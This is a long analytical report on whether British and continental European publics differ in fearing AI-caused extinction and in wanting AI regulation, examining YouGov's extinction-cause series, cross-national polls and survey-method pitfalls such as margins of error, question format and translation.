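# British and continental European public opinion on AI catastrophe and AI regulation

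## The question, and what surveys can say about it

Pollsters have asked people in Britain and continental Europe about artificial intelligence (AI) since the 2010s, but in 2023 the answers took on a new political meaning. That spring the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement, signed by senior figures in the field, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded that the government was looking very carefully at the matter. YouGov (2023) cited his remark alongside its own polling on the end of humanity. In November Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union spent the same year finishing its AI Act, which is based mainly on product safety and fundamental rights. The Act bans a few uses of AI and puts duties on companies whose systems help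 decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan.

So the leaders described the problem differently, but it is much less clear whether their voters did. British ministers may have spoken of extinction because the British public already worried about it. Or they may have taken the idea from researchers and company heads, while the public thought about AI in much the same way as people on the continent. Polls can help to choose between these explanations, but only where a pollster asked people in Britain and on the continent the same question, in the same way and at about the same time, which is rare.

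### Two accounts of the gap

One explanation, which can be called the public-gap account, is that the British and continental publics differ and each set of leaders spoke to the worries at home. If so, British adults should be more likely than French, German or Spanish adults to believe that AI could cause human extinction or a disaster of similar scale. The gap should be bigger than chance would produce and appear in more than one year and with more than one form of question. Continental respondents should lean more towards worries about rights and faulty products, and perhaps towards regulation.

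The elite-gap account holds that Britain and the continent differ only in their politicians, officials and advisers. If so, surveys should find similar British and continental shares, whether high or low, and larger differences within each country, between young and old or between men and women. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes research that found a similar pattern. YouGov data from more than 11,000 adults in the UK and seven EU countries showed remarkably similar social divides across these countries in how people view tools such as ChatGPT. Because that research concerned generative AI and jobs, it makes the elite-gap account plausible for AI in general but doesn't show whether the account holds for views on extinction.

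A large gap between British and continental public opinion would refute the elite-gap account, but a small observed gap supports it only if the survey was precise enough to detect a large one. The publics may also differ on one kind of attitude and agree on another, in which case both accounts are partly right.

### Unease, catastrophe and regulation

Because of that last possibility, this report treats three attitudes separately. General unease means being nervous or concerned about AI, or viewing it negatively overall, without specifying a particular harm. Catastrophe belief is the view that AI could end humanity or come close to doing so. Demand for regulation is a preference about what governments should do.

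Helen, an invented respondent, is a translator in Leeds who has lost half her commissions to software. She tells a pollster that AI makes her very nervous. When the pollster shows her a list of things that might wipe out the human race and lets her pick three, she picks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic, because killer AI seems to her like something from a film. She also wants strict rules on AI, to protect her trade. Helen scores high on unease, zero on catastrophe belief and high on demand for regulation. A newspaper that had only her first answer could count her among the Britons who "fear AI", and a reader could easily assume, wrongly, that she supports Sunak's framing.

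Real samples split in the same way. In 2023, YouGov found that 17% of Britons chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, while 64% wanted the government to make contingency plans against threats from robots and AI. Asking only one of those questions would have given a very partial picture of their views.

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, make a related distinction between what people believe, feel and do. In the 189 opinion studies they examined, 88% of the questions were about beliefs and evaluations, 4% about emotions and 7% about behaviour. They also warn that support or opposition in a survey is a poor guide to whether an attitude affects anyone's political behaviour, so a majority that favours regulation would not necessarily change its vote over it.

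### How pollsters find people

In a probability sample, interviewers approach people chosen at random from a full list, such as addresses or phone numbers. Everyone on the list has a known chance of selection, so statisticians can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the truth. In an online panel, people volunteer and give the company their details. The company picks a group of them that resembles the population, then weights the answers to correct the remaining mismatch. Most polls in Britain now use online panels, according to the British Polling Council's *FAQs About Polling*, and so do YouGov's surveys.

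Random sampling is uncommon in public opinion research on AI too. Of 112 studies in the database that Dreksler and colleagues used, 18% had probability samples and 39% made some effort to match an online sample to the population. The other 43% recruited online with no quotas or adjustments.

Polling organisations disagree about how much it matters whether a survey's participants are randomly selected. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a test that gave the same questionnaire to three randomly recruited panels and three volunteer ones, with nearly 30,000 US adults in all. The British Polling Council says the history of opinion polling shows that quota surveys can be just as reliable as random ones.

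When comparing countries, the size of the bias matters less than whether it is the same in each. A panel of people who like filling in online forms probably understates unease about AI. If the British and Italian panels both understate it by five points, the errors cancel when one figure is subtracted from the other. If the Italian panel understates it by eight points instead, the measured difference between the countries is off by three points.

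Whether people are interviewed by telephone or online also affects their answers. People on the phone more often choose the options they heard last, and people at a screen those at the top of the list, according to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*; with a live interviewer they also shade their answers more towards what sounds acceptable. The gap between a telephone figure for Germany and an online figure for Britain is therefore not a reliable measure of the difference in opinion.

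YouGov and Ipsos sample Great Britain, while some official surveys cover the whole United Kingdom. Northern Ireland has under 3% of the UK population, so including it hardly changes a national percentage, but each figure should still be labelled with the area it covers.

### How the question shapes the answer

YouGov's question about causes of extinction shows respondents a list and asks them to choose up to three. A list can remind people of answers they would not have thought of themselves. After the 2008 American presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most. Of those shown a list, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who answered in their own words. In the second group, 43% gave an answer that was not on the list, compared with 8% of the first. An unprompted question is therefore the better test of salience, meaning how readily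 an issue comes to mind. Rethink Priorities (2024) used one in Great Britain, giving respondents three blank spaces for the most likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years. However, Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* reports that more people leave open-ended questions unanswered, both online and by phone.

A pick-three list also makes respondents choose between risks. Someone who thinks AI is quite likely to destroy humanity but ranks it fourth counts the same as someone who finds the idea absurd, and a war scare can push AI down the ranking even if nobody changes their mind about AI. A concern scale doesn't require that choice. When YouGov asked Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were, from "very" to "not at all", about the possibility that AI would end the human race, a respondent could be very concerned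 about that and about a dozen other things. A scale will therefore probably produce higher numbers than a list, even when the underlying beliefs are the same.

Agree/disagree questions are biased toward agreement because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear. Pew Research Center finds this habit stronger among less educated and less informed respondents, and recommends offering a choice between two statements instead. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports one agree/disagree question from a late 2025 poll of 1,928 UK adults, in which 89% agreed that AI products should wait until someone has proved them safe, even if this slows things down. YouGov's trade-off question instead offers a choice between effective regulation and technology that "can be developed freely, even if this means that the industry is less regulated" (quoted in Euronews, 2025).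 Mentioning a downside in the question can also change answers substantially. In a January 2003 Pew Research Center poll, support for military action in Iraq fell from 68% to 43% when the wording mentioned that thousands of US troops might become casualties. Because the 89% and any figure from the trade-off question measure different things, a gap between them is not evidence of a difference between countries.

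Published shares also depend on how many people answer "don't know". In YouGov's *Human extinction 2022* (2022), 27% of 1,747 British adults said an extinction event was more likely to come from technology, 51% said the environment, and 22% didn't know. Excluding the undecided, technology's share rises to 35%. If one country's respondents say "don't know" more freely than another's, or if one pollster hides the option, the published shares will differ even where the people who do have a view split identically. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* puts neutral and "don't know" answers on AI's merits at 41 to 45% in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary.

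Translation makes polls across several countries harder to interpret than polls in one country. A noun on a list, such as "nuclear war", translates with little loss of meaning, but words for moods and policies are harder to match. English "concerned" falls between mild interest and worry, and a French translator of "regulation" must choose between *réglementation*, which suggests written rules, and *régulation*, which suggests looser steering. This is some reason to trust cross-country differences on the extinction list more than equally large differences on nervousness or regulation.

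### How large a gap has to be

Suppose 15% of a British sample and 12% of a German one pick AI as a likely cause of extinction. A second pair of samples, drawn the same day, would give slightly different shares. For two independent samples Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, gives the 95% margin of error of the difference as

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

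where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares, written as proportions, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of respondents. Each fraction is the chance variation (the variance) in one country's figure. The two add up because luck in the British draw has nothing to do with luck in the German one.

With samples of 2,000 Britons and 1,000 Germans, and both shares near 13%, $p(1-p)$ is 0.1131. The two fractions are then 0.000057 and 0.000113, the square root of their sum is 0.0130, and the margin is 0.0255, or about 2.6 percentage points. Surveys of this size cannot distinguish smaller gaps from chance. The three-point gap in the example is slightly larger than the margin. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller German sample, so doubling the British one to 4,000 would only reduce the margin to 2.3 points.

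The margin of "plus or minus 3 points" that polls usually carry applies to one share near 50% in a random sample of 1,000, so it is the wrong margin for comparing two samples. Sturgis and Kuha (2018), in *‘New poll suggests…’*, point out that the difference between two such samples has a margin of 4.4 points. For regulation, where shares are much closer to 50%, the difference between samples of 2,000 and 1,000 has a margin of about 3.8 points.

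These calculations assume random samples, and quota panels meet that assumption only approximately. Weighting widens the margin of error further, since a few heavily weighted respondents can swing the total. In an example from Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, an online calculator, weighting leaves a sample of 1,000 with the precision of 667. The same loss of precision in both countries in the example above would widen the margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, which is more than the gap between 15% and 12%. Sturgis and Kuha recommend bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling a poll's own respondents to see how much the result varies. But that requires the individual responses, and pollsters mostly publish tables.

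It is safest to treat 2.6 points as a minimum. Comparing Britain with five countries also creates a roughly one-in-five chance that at least one gap will exceed that threshold by luck.

### The surveys

Three of the nine sets of questions below are about extinction. The rest are about general unease, AI at work or regulation. The three official surveys among them cannot be used to compare Britain with the continent. Two are UK government surveys, the tracker of attitudes to data and AI and the Office for National Statistics' (ONS) Opinions and Lifestyle Survey, and they do not cover the continent. The third, Eurobarometer, is the EU's survey series and covers the member states, which have not included Britain since 2020. Pew Research Center's surveys and the Ipsos AI Monitor, which is summarised in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), cover both Britain and the continent.

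| Survey | European countries | Mode | Fieldwork | Asks about extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, extinction-cause question | Great Britain | Online panel | From 2016 | Yes, prompted list |
| YouGov, nine-country study | Great Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain | Online panel | August 2025 | Yes, prompted list |
| Rethink Priorities | Great Britain | Online | July–August 2024 | Yes, unprompted |
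| UK government tracker | United Kingdom | Mainly online | From 2021 | No |
| ONS Opinions and Lifestyle Survey | Great Britain | Online and telephone | From 2023 | No |
| Eurobarometer on AI and work | 27 EU states | Face to face | Spring 2024 | No |
| Ipsos AI Monitor | Great Britain and ten continental countries, among others | Online | March–April 2025 | No |
| Pew Research Center | UK and nine continental countries | Telephone | January–April 2025 | No |
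| YouGov, regulation trade-off question | Great Britain; France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain | Online panel | Autumn 2025 (EU countries) | No |

Three of the surveys included a question about extinction, but two of those covered only Britain. The direct comparison of British and continental belief in catastrophe therefore relies on one company's survey from a single month.

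## YouGov's British question on the causes of human extinction, 2016 to 2026

YouGov published its first British survey on human extinction in 2016, the day after a US presidential debate in which Donald Trump called nuclear weapons, not global warming, the biggest threat facing America. It has polled on the subject several times since. The series began six years before the release of ChatGPT, so it covers British opinion before and after the extinction warnings of 2023.

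### The question and four sets of answers

In January 2022, YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 adults in Great Britain which of ten threats, "if any", were the most likely to cause human extinction. Respondents could choose up to three from nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic, an asteroid, an extreme seismic event such as a volcanic eruption, the bees dying out, a solar flare, a religious apocalypse, robots or artificial intelligence, and an alien invasion. "Other" and "don't know" were also available. The question just before this one asked whether technology or the environment was the more likely cause, and gave AI as an example of technology. Even so, only 7% of respondents chose robots or AI.

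The list of causes has varied slightly. In 2016 it also included a zombie outbreak. *Likelihood of various human extinction events* (Field, 2023), an entry in an academic catalogue of British surveys, lists a zombie apocalypse among the keywords for the 2023 survey too. Aliens and zombies attracted only 2% in 2016, so adding or removing them can hardly have affected the share for AI. Field reports that YouGov interviewed 2,076 adults online on 31 May and 1 June 2023.

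The table shows the percentage of British adults who chose each threat. The last column shows the percentage who wanted the government to prepare for threats from robots and AI.

| Survey | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic | Robots / AI | Want a government plan for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 38 | 31 | 27 | 5 | 27 |
| January 2022 | 43 | 42 | 30 | 7 | 43 |
| February 2022 | 61 | 41 | about 30 | 7 | 44 |
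| June 2023 | 55 | 38 | 29 | 17 | 64 |

The rise from 5% to 7% took more than five years, and rounding and chance could account for most of it. The later 10-point rise to 17% is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 2 points for samples of 1,747 and 2,076. According to YouGov (2023), AI was the only threat on the list whose share rose in those 15 months.

The share of people choosing AI rose from a very low base. In January 2022, AI tied with solar flares for seventh place out of ten. By June 2023 it had probably overtaken bees dying out, which 16% had chosen in January 2022, but more than three times as many people chose nuclear war as chose AI, and more than twice as many chose climate change.

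The timing of the 2023 survey makes the 17% hard to interpret. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement on 30 May 2023, the day before YouGov's fieldwork began. YouGov had not asked the question since February 2022, so it is impossible to tell whether the AI share rose gradually over the winter, which would reflect a fairly settled change of view, or jumped after the statement, which could be little more than a reaction to that week's headlines.

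### What a choice of three threats can measure

The answers are good evidence of how people rank threats, but they are almost no help in estimating how probable people think extinction is, because respondents can name the most likely cause of an event they don't expect to happen.

In January 2022, 23% of British adults told YouGov that humans would never die out, but only 14% answered "don't know" when YouGov then asked what would cause extinction. Even if everyone who answered "don't know" was among the 23%, at least 9% of the sample said that extinction would never happen and still chose a cause for it.

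YouGov also asked how likely an extinction event was in the respondent's own lifetime, which comes closer to measuring fear. In January 2022, 9% called it likely (2% very likely, 7% somewhat likely) and 57% very unlikely. In June 2023 the share calling it likely was no higher than the year before, remaining between 9 and 11%, although the share naming AI as a possible cause had more than doubled. The simplest reading is that Britons had changed their minds about what might cause extinction, but not about how likely it was in their lifetime.

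The two figures also limit how many people can have held the view that the 2023 warnings were meant to convey. At most 11% of British adults expected extinction in their lifetime, so no more than 11% can have both expected it and named AI as a likely cause. At least 6 points of the 17% who named AI, or about a third of them, therefore did not think extinction likely while they were alive. If people who expected extinction soon named AI at the same rate as everyone else, only about 2% of adults held both beliefs. The overlap is probably higher, since people who take AI risk seriously tend to think of it as near.

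The question also does not measure how worried respondents are about the threats they choose. A respondent who is very worried about AI counts the same as one who selects it only to fill a third choice.

Respondents had only three choices, so choosing one cause left less room for others. In January 2022, 10% of people who had voted Conservative in 2019 chose AI, compared with 6% of Labour voters and 3% of Liberal Democrats. This doesn't necessarily show that Conservatives were more afraid of AI. Only 30% of them chose climate change, compared with 61% of Labour voters, which left Conservatives with more choices for other causes. They were also more likely than Labour voters to choose asteroids (30% against 23%) and solar flares (9% against 4%), probably for the same reason. Similarly, if people in one country worry more about the climate than people in another, they may choose AI less often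 without being any less worried about it.

This effect is probably modest, though. The sum of the shares in the January 2022 results implies that people who named any threat named about 2.4 on average. At least three in ten of them must therefore have named fewer than the three allowed, so they could have added AI without dropping another threat.

### How news moves the answers

The clearest case of a news event changing the answers is Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In January, 43% of British adults chose nuclear war, and when YouGov repeated the survey after the invasion, 61% did. The shares for all the other threats hardly changed, and AI stayed at 7%. People seem to have added nuclear war to their answers without dropping anything else, which was possible because they had left some of their choices unused.

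Some of that 18-point rise is reasonable, because the danger of nuclear war had gone up. But the question has no time limit, and about half of the Britons who had put a date on human extinction in January thought it was more than 1,000 years away. A war in 2022 should not make much difference to a considered opinion about something so distant. Many respondents probably named whatever danger was on their minds that week.

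Fifteen months later, however, with the war still going on, 55% chose nuclear war, so two thirds of the increase had lasted. If AI followed the same course after June 2023, its share would have fallen by a few points once the extinction statement left the front pages, but stayed well above the 7% of the year before. The analogy is limited because the war in Ukraine remained in the news every day, while coverage of AI extinction came and went.

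### Support for contingency plans

After the list of causes, YouGov asked whether the government should be developing "realistic contingency plans" for each threat. Support for planning against robots and AI has changed faster than any other figure in the series. YouGov reported a rise from 27% in 2016 to 43% in January 2022, the biggest change for any threat, and by June 2023 support had reached 64%.

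The majority of almost two thirds who wanted a plan for AI is weaker evidence of alarm than the 17% who named AI as a likely cause of extinction. Respondents gave up nothing by supporting a plan, and they could support all ten. Planning also makes sense for unlikely events, just as people buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire. In January 2022, only 16% of British adults thought the bees dying out was among the most likely causes of extinction, but 72% wanted a plan for it, and 15% wanted the government to prepare for an alien invasion. Solar flares were named as a likely cause by 7%, and 46% wanted a plan for them, nearly the same as for AI (7% and 43%).

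YouGov also did not mention extinction in the planning question itself. Someone thinking of AI-assisted fraud or a software failure in a hospital could ask for a contingency plan against "robots / artificial intelligence" without believing that robots or AI would ever cause human extinction.

The party breakdown suggests that the two items measure different attitudes. Of the three parties' voters, Liberal Democrats were the least likely to name AI as a cause of extinction (3%) and the most likely to want a plan for it (54%). Conservatives were the most likely to name it and the least likely to want a plan (39%). YouGov interviewed only 156 Liberal Democrats, but the 15-point gap on planning is too large to attribute to the small sample.

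The two series also moved at different times. Between 2016 and January 2022, support for AI planning rose by 16 points, while the share naming AI as a cause rose by 2. This may be partly because Covid made people keener on preparation in general. Support for pandemic planning rose by 11 points over the same years, and support for climate planning by 6. Between February 2022 and June 2023, support for AI planning rose by 20 points and the share naming AI as a cause rose by 10.

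The 64% does show that planning for AI had become a mainstream demand by the time Sunak said his government was looking at the risk. About as many people wanted planning for volcanic eruptions and tsunamis (64%) and asteroids (62%), but far more wanted it for nuclear threats (88%), pandemics (87%) and climate change (82%). Many of those who wanted planning for AI probably doubted it would be done well, since 68% of Britons in a separate YouGov survey at about that time had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

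### What comes to mind first

All the results so far come from surveys in which YouGov had already raised the subject of extinction, and answering questions about asteroids and nuclear war may have influenced what respondents said about AI. In May 2023 YouGov instead asked Britons what they thought of first when the topic of AI came up. The danger to humanity's survival came first for 17%, and the effect on everyday life, such as jobs and society, came first for 52%.

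This 17% equals the share who picked AI from the extinction list soon afterwards, but YouGov asked the two questions in separate surveys, so the two groups may not be the same people.

YouGov repeated the question around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The answers had barely changed after six months of warnings about extinction. 18% of Britons thought first of humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of jobs and society. Attitudes on the survey's other questions had also stayed constant.

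That result matters for the choice between the public-gap and elite-gap accounts. If ministers had been responding to a fear already prominent among voters, more than a sixth of the public would probably have had it in mind. If the summit was meant to make extinction more prominent, it had not done so by the week it took place. The Trades Union Congress urged Sunak that week not to lose sight of AI's present threat to jobs, a concern closer to what most Britons thought of first.

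Many people held these views lightly. In November, only 7% of Britons said they had a great deal of understanding of what AI is, and about half said they had little or none. Opinions like these can change quickly when the news does, but they were stable between May and November, perhaps because the news in those months repeated a warning people had already heard.

### British polling in 2026

Warnings became much more frequent in the summer of 2026. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the big American AI laboratories signed a letter calling for international coordination to slow the most advanced systems. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in protest at what he saw as out-of-control development. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* describes the letter and the resignation, along with a dispute about how OpenAI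 and Anthropic were using their recent security incidents to argue for regulation. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

If these events affected the AI answer as the invasion of Ukraine affected the nuclear one, a new survey that autumn would probably have shown a figure well above 17%. YouGov does not appear to have published one. Its latest British result seems to be from August 2025, when it asked the question as part of its nine-country study, so the series cannot show how the incidents of July to September 2026 affected British opinion.

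YouGov's one-question poll of 10 September, *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life …* (2026), asked Britons whether that prospect was realistic or unrealistic. It is a more direct test of belief in an AI catastrophe because AI doesn't compete with other threats, but the answers can't extend a series built on a list of ten threats. The trend in general unease is clearer. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published the same month, reported growing worry after the week's warnings.

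In an Opinium poll that the radio station LBC published in September, almost one in four British respondents said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity. The figure was about a third among 18-to-34-year-olds, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Evidence about behaviour is rare in this field, but this result depends on people's own account of their motives, and the great majority of those who had changed their use had cut back rather than stopped. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, from October, reported in its headline that half of Britons still used AI every week, and it singled out worries about privacy and trust.

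Opinium also found that 37% of UK adults wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and a further 18% wanted to stop it altogether, a total of 55%. A Public First poll for Politico, which used different wording, found 51% of UK adults in favour of a pause.

The autumn's polls produced very different results on belief in catastrophe. TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI* reports a Censuswide survey of 2,000 British adults in which 19% considered AI a "threat to humanity". Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that nearly two thirds of UK adults in the Public First poll saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity. The polls were only weeks apart, and the gap of more than 40 points reflects a difference in which answers were counted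 rather than a change in opinion. A concern scale had a similar effect in December 2025, when YouGov reported that 75% of UK adults were worried about AI as an eventual threat to humanity.

Public First's scale ran from no risk, through very low, moderate and substantial risk, to the near-certain destruction of humanity. People without a firm opinion often choose a middle answer, so the totals depend heavily on whether "moderate" is counted. In France, 62.3% of adults saw at least a moderate risk, but the figure is 35.7% without the "moderate" answers. The British total would presumably fall in a similar way. Even so, an average of 12% across the six countries polled thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, a much stronger view than choosing AI from a list of possible causes of extinction implies.

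Public First interviewed more than 2,000 people in each of several countries, including the UK, France, Germany and Spain, between 13 and 15 September. Like YouGov's poll of August 2025, it allows a like-for-like comparison of belief in catastrophe. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that the share seeing at least a moderate risk of destruction ranged from 55% to 65%, with a margin of error of 2.2 points for each country. Germany and Spain were clearly lower in that range than Britain and France, which were both near the top. British and French opinion hardly differed, even though the French government had spent 2023 moving towards the AI Act rather than Bletchley-style warnings of extinction.

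## The same extinction question in Britain and five continental countries

In August 2025 YouGov asked adults in Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Australia, Canada and the United States about possible causes of human extinction. The list of threats was the same in every country, so the method is unlikely to explain any difference between Britain and the continent.

AI ranked low in all nine countries. YouGov reports that 9% to 16% of adults in each country included robots or AI among their three choices, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war. A YouGov research paper by English, Posthofen and colleagues, based on the same survey, gives averages across the nine countries: 61% for nuclear war, 40% for climate change, 30% for a pandemic, 14% for the bees dying out and 13% for AI.

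The survey was large for this field, with about 12,000 respondents. National samples ranged from 947 adults in Denmark to 2,316 in Germany, with 2,192 in Britain, according to *AI in Germany*, a summary of the German results by the trade site Ecommerce Germany. The six European samples have the same sizes as those in YouGov's *Eurotrack Survey Results* (2025), a political poll from the same fortnight, so people probably answered the AI questions in the same sitting as questions about Russia, Iran and Donald Trump. If the political questions came first, they may have made some respondents think of nuclear war, but they would have done so in all six countries.

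### Where Britain could stand

Neither of YouGov's two reports gives a separate AI figure for Britain or for any of the five continental countries, so they do not show where Britain ranked. The range and the average do, however, limit how far Britain's figure can have been from the others.

Britain differs from any one continental country by at most 7 points, which would put one at 16% and the other at 9%. Britain's figure could be the higher or the lower of the two.

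The nine-country average of 13% helps limit how far Britain's share could be from the continental average. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the US share at 16%, the top of the range. If the nine-country average weights each country equally, the nine shares add up to 117. If Britain, Australia and Canada were also at 16%, the four English-speaking countries would account for 64 of that total. The remaining 53 would give the five continental countries an average of 10.6%, 5.4 points below Britain. At the other extreme, if Britain, Australia and Canada were all at 9%, the continental average would be 14.8%, 5.8 points above Britain. Rounding in the published average could increase either gap by about a point.

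So Britain's lead over the five continental countries, if it had one, was probably no more than about 6 points. A lead that large would still be detectable in the survey. The table applies Franklin's formula for the difference between two polls to each pair of countries, with both shares assumed to be near the 13% average.

| Compared with Britain (2,192 adults) | Sample | Margin on the gap, in points | Margin allowing for weighting |
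|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 947 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| France | 1,002 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Germany | 2,316 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Italy | 1,035 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Spain | 1,056 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

The last column assumes that weights varied as much as in the American results, where YouGov reports a standard deviation of 0.851 around a mean of one. A standard approximation divides the sample size by one plus the square of that figure, which makes the 1,128 American responses about as precise as an unweighted sample of 650 and widens every margin by almost a third. British and continental weights may have varied less, in which case the true margins lie between the two columns.

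A gap of 4 points or more between Britain and any of the five countries is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but a gap of 2 points could easily be. Averaging the five continental samples reduces the margin of error to about 2 points, even with weighting.

The true range across the nine countries is probably narrower than 7 points. If exactly 13% of adults in every country held this view, samples of these sizes would still typically produce a gap of 3 or 4 points between the highest and lowest results. Chance alone would not readily produce a 7-point range, so some of the countries probably do differ. But sampling error probably made the lowest result a little too low and the highest a little too high.

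On almost every other topic in the survey, YouGov says the English-speaking publics were more negative than the continental ones. On extinction it mentions no such divide, and says only that relatively few Westerners chose AI. This is weak evidence about Britain's position. YouGov had described the pattern several times, so it would probably have noted if all four English-speaking publics had also been more likely to choose AI, though it could have left out a small difference.

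If 16% of Britons and 9% of Danes chose AI, Britons were nearly twice as likely to choose it, and a politician might reasonably call that a different climate of opinion. But 84% of Britons would still have left AI off their list, so the gap alone would not explain why a British government built its AI diplomacy around extinction.

Among Americans, 21% of those under 30 chose AI, compared with 11% of those aged 65 or over. That 10-point difference is wider than the gap between any two of the nine countries. The elite-gap account predicts this pattern, but confirming that it holds in Europe would require the British and continental age tables.

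### Where the publics do differ

The countries differed much more on the rest of the questionnaire. When YouGov asked for people's overall feelings about AI, 25% of Britons were positive and 38 or 39% negative. Spaniards were more positive than negative, by 37% to 21%, and so were Germans, by 34% to 28%. In every country, a third or more were neither.

YouGov also asked whether AI's benefits for society outweigh its drawbacks. English and colleagues give the figures for each country:

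| | Benefits outweigh drawbacks (%) | Drawbacks outweigh benefits (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 28 | 31 | −3 |
| France | 31 | 27 | +4 |
| Germany | 35 | 24 | +11 |
| Italy | 36 | 22 | +14 |
| Denmark | 42 | 14 | +28 |
| Spain | 49 | 18 | +31 |

Britain ranks lowest, but France is close to it. The margin of error on the difference between a British and a French share is about 3.4 points, or 4.5 with weighting, so the two countries are barely distinguishable on either answer. France is much further from Spain than from Britain, so on this evidence it is a mistake to treat "the continent" as having one view of AI.

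Other results also put France near Britain. The two countries had the same net score, −20, for AI's effect on the running of government. (A net score is the percentage who see a positive effect minus the percentage who see a negative one.) Spain was at zero and Denmark at +7. In YouGov's polls later in 2025, the French were more negative than the British about AI's effect on the economy (−14 against −10) but less negative about its effect on society (−13 against −23). In YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets*, 27% of the French and 25% of Britons said they were "concerned" about AI's growing role in everyday life.

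Britain stood out most on jobs and culture. Among the 17 areas of life that YouGov asked about in August 2025, the countries differed most on job security. Britain had the lowest net score, at −56, compared with +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain. Britain was also lowest on creative culture (such as art, music, film and games), at −25, compared with +17 in Italy and +30 in Spain. The gaps between Britain and Spain have a margin of error of at most about 7 points before weighting, so they are far too large to be chance.

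A net score makes differences look bigger than an ordinary percentage does, because a person who switches from "positive" to "negative" counts twice. The 66-point gap between Britain and Spain on job security is what you would get if about a third of the public gave the opposite answer. That third is still nearly five times the largest possible gap on extinction.

But the Italian and Spanish scores on job security seem inconsistent with another result from the same survey. In every country, including Italy and Spain, at least 45% said that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, and this was the most common answer. Someone could think that AI has helped job security so far and will harm it later, but it would be strange for a whole public to hold both views.

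Translation might explain it. The Spanish *seguridad laboral* and the Italian *sicurezza sul lavoro* look like "job security" but usually mean safety at work. If YouGov's translators used these phrases, many respondents would have been rating whether AI prevents accidents. YouGov's reports don't give the Spanish or Italian wording, so this is only a guess.

The question about future jobs is a safer comparison because "more jobs will be lost than created" is hard to misread. On that question, 66% of Britons were pessimistic, the same share as in Australia and the highest of the nine countries. The figure was 57% in Germany and 45% in the lowest country. Britain was still the most pessimistic of the six European countries, but its lead ranged from 9 points over Germany to at most 21 points, which is more believable than the gap on job security.

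Britons were less unusual when YouGov asked about their own work. In every country, most workers were not worried about AI's effect on their current job, and the English-speaking countries were scattered through the ranking. In the English-speaking countries, 33 to 36% of people were worried about their future careers, compared with 21 to 28% in the five continental ones. Among adults under 30, the figures were 40 to 49% and 23 to 38%, respectively.

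These figures can be compared only within the same survey. MIA's *Third of German residents fear losing job to AI, dpa survey reveals* (2025) reports that YouGov also polled 2,175 eligible voters in Germany for the news agency dpa that month, and found 34% worried about losing their job because of AI. In the nine-country survey, 22% of Germans were worried about AI's effect on their future career. Comparing the dpa figure with the British one would make the two publics look equally anxious.

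As in the other countries, more Britons thought AI had been good than bad for healthcare and for everyday tasks at home and at work. They were most pessimistic about its effects on work, culture and public life. 57% of Britons thought AI had harmed news and the media, compared with 51% of Germans, 47% of the French, 43% of Danes and 42% of Italians. Only 6% of Britons thought it had been good for democracy, the lowest share in the survey.

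Britons were more negative than Americans about AI's effect on job security (−56 against −46) and on creative culture (−25 against −10). But no country had a higher share than the United States who named AI as a likely cause of extinction, so Britain can at most have equalled it. If pessimism about jobs and culture easily led to fear of extinction, the British share should have been higher. Two countries are too few to establish a rule, but they show that one public can be more pessimistic than another about AI's effect on daily life without being more inclined to think that it will end humanity.

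British respondents were more troubled than continental ones by AI's effects on jobs, culture and democratic life. This fits badly with one prediction of the public-gap account. If leaders on each side had addressed their own public's worries, continental respondents should have been more troubled by these effects, since EU law deals with problems of that kind. The largest measured differences between Britain and the continent concern subjects closer to those of the AI Act than to those of the Bletchley Park summit.

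### Whether a list of three hides a larger gap

The extinction question could miss a real difference between countries because it doesn't count people who fear AI but rank it fourth. If Britain had many more such people than Germany or Spain, public opinion could differ greatly even though the results were similar.

The objection is right that the list understates the level of concern. In late 2024, 36% of the 1,110 Americans YouGov surveyed were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*). Nine months later, 16% of Americans chose AI from the list. If concern hadn't changed in between, the list would have missed more than half of the people who were concerned, even if everyone who chose AI was among them.

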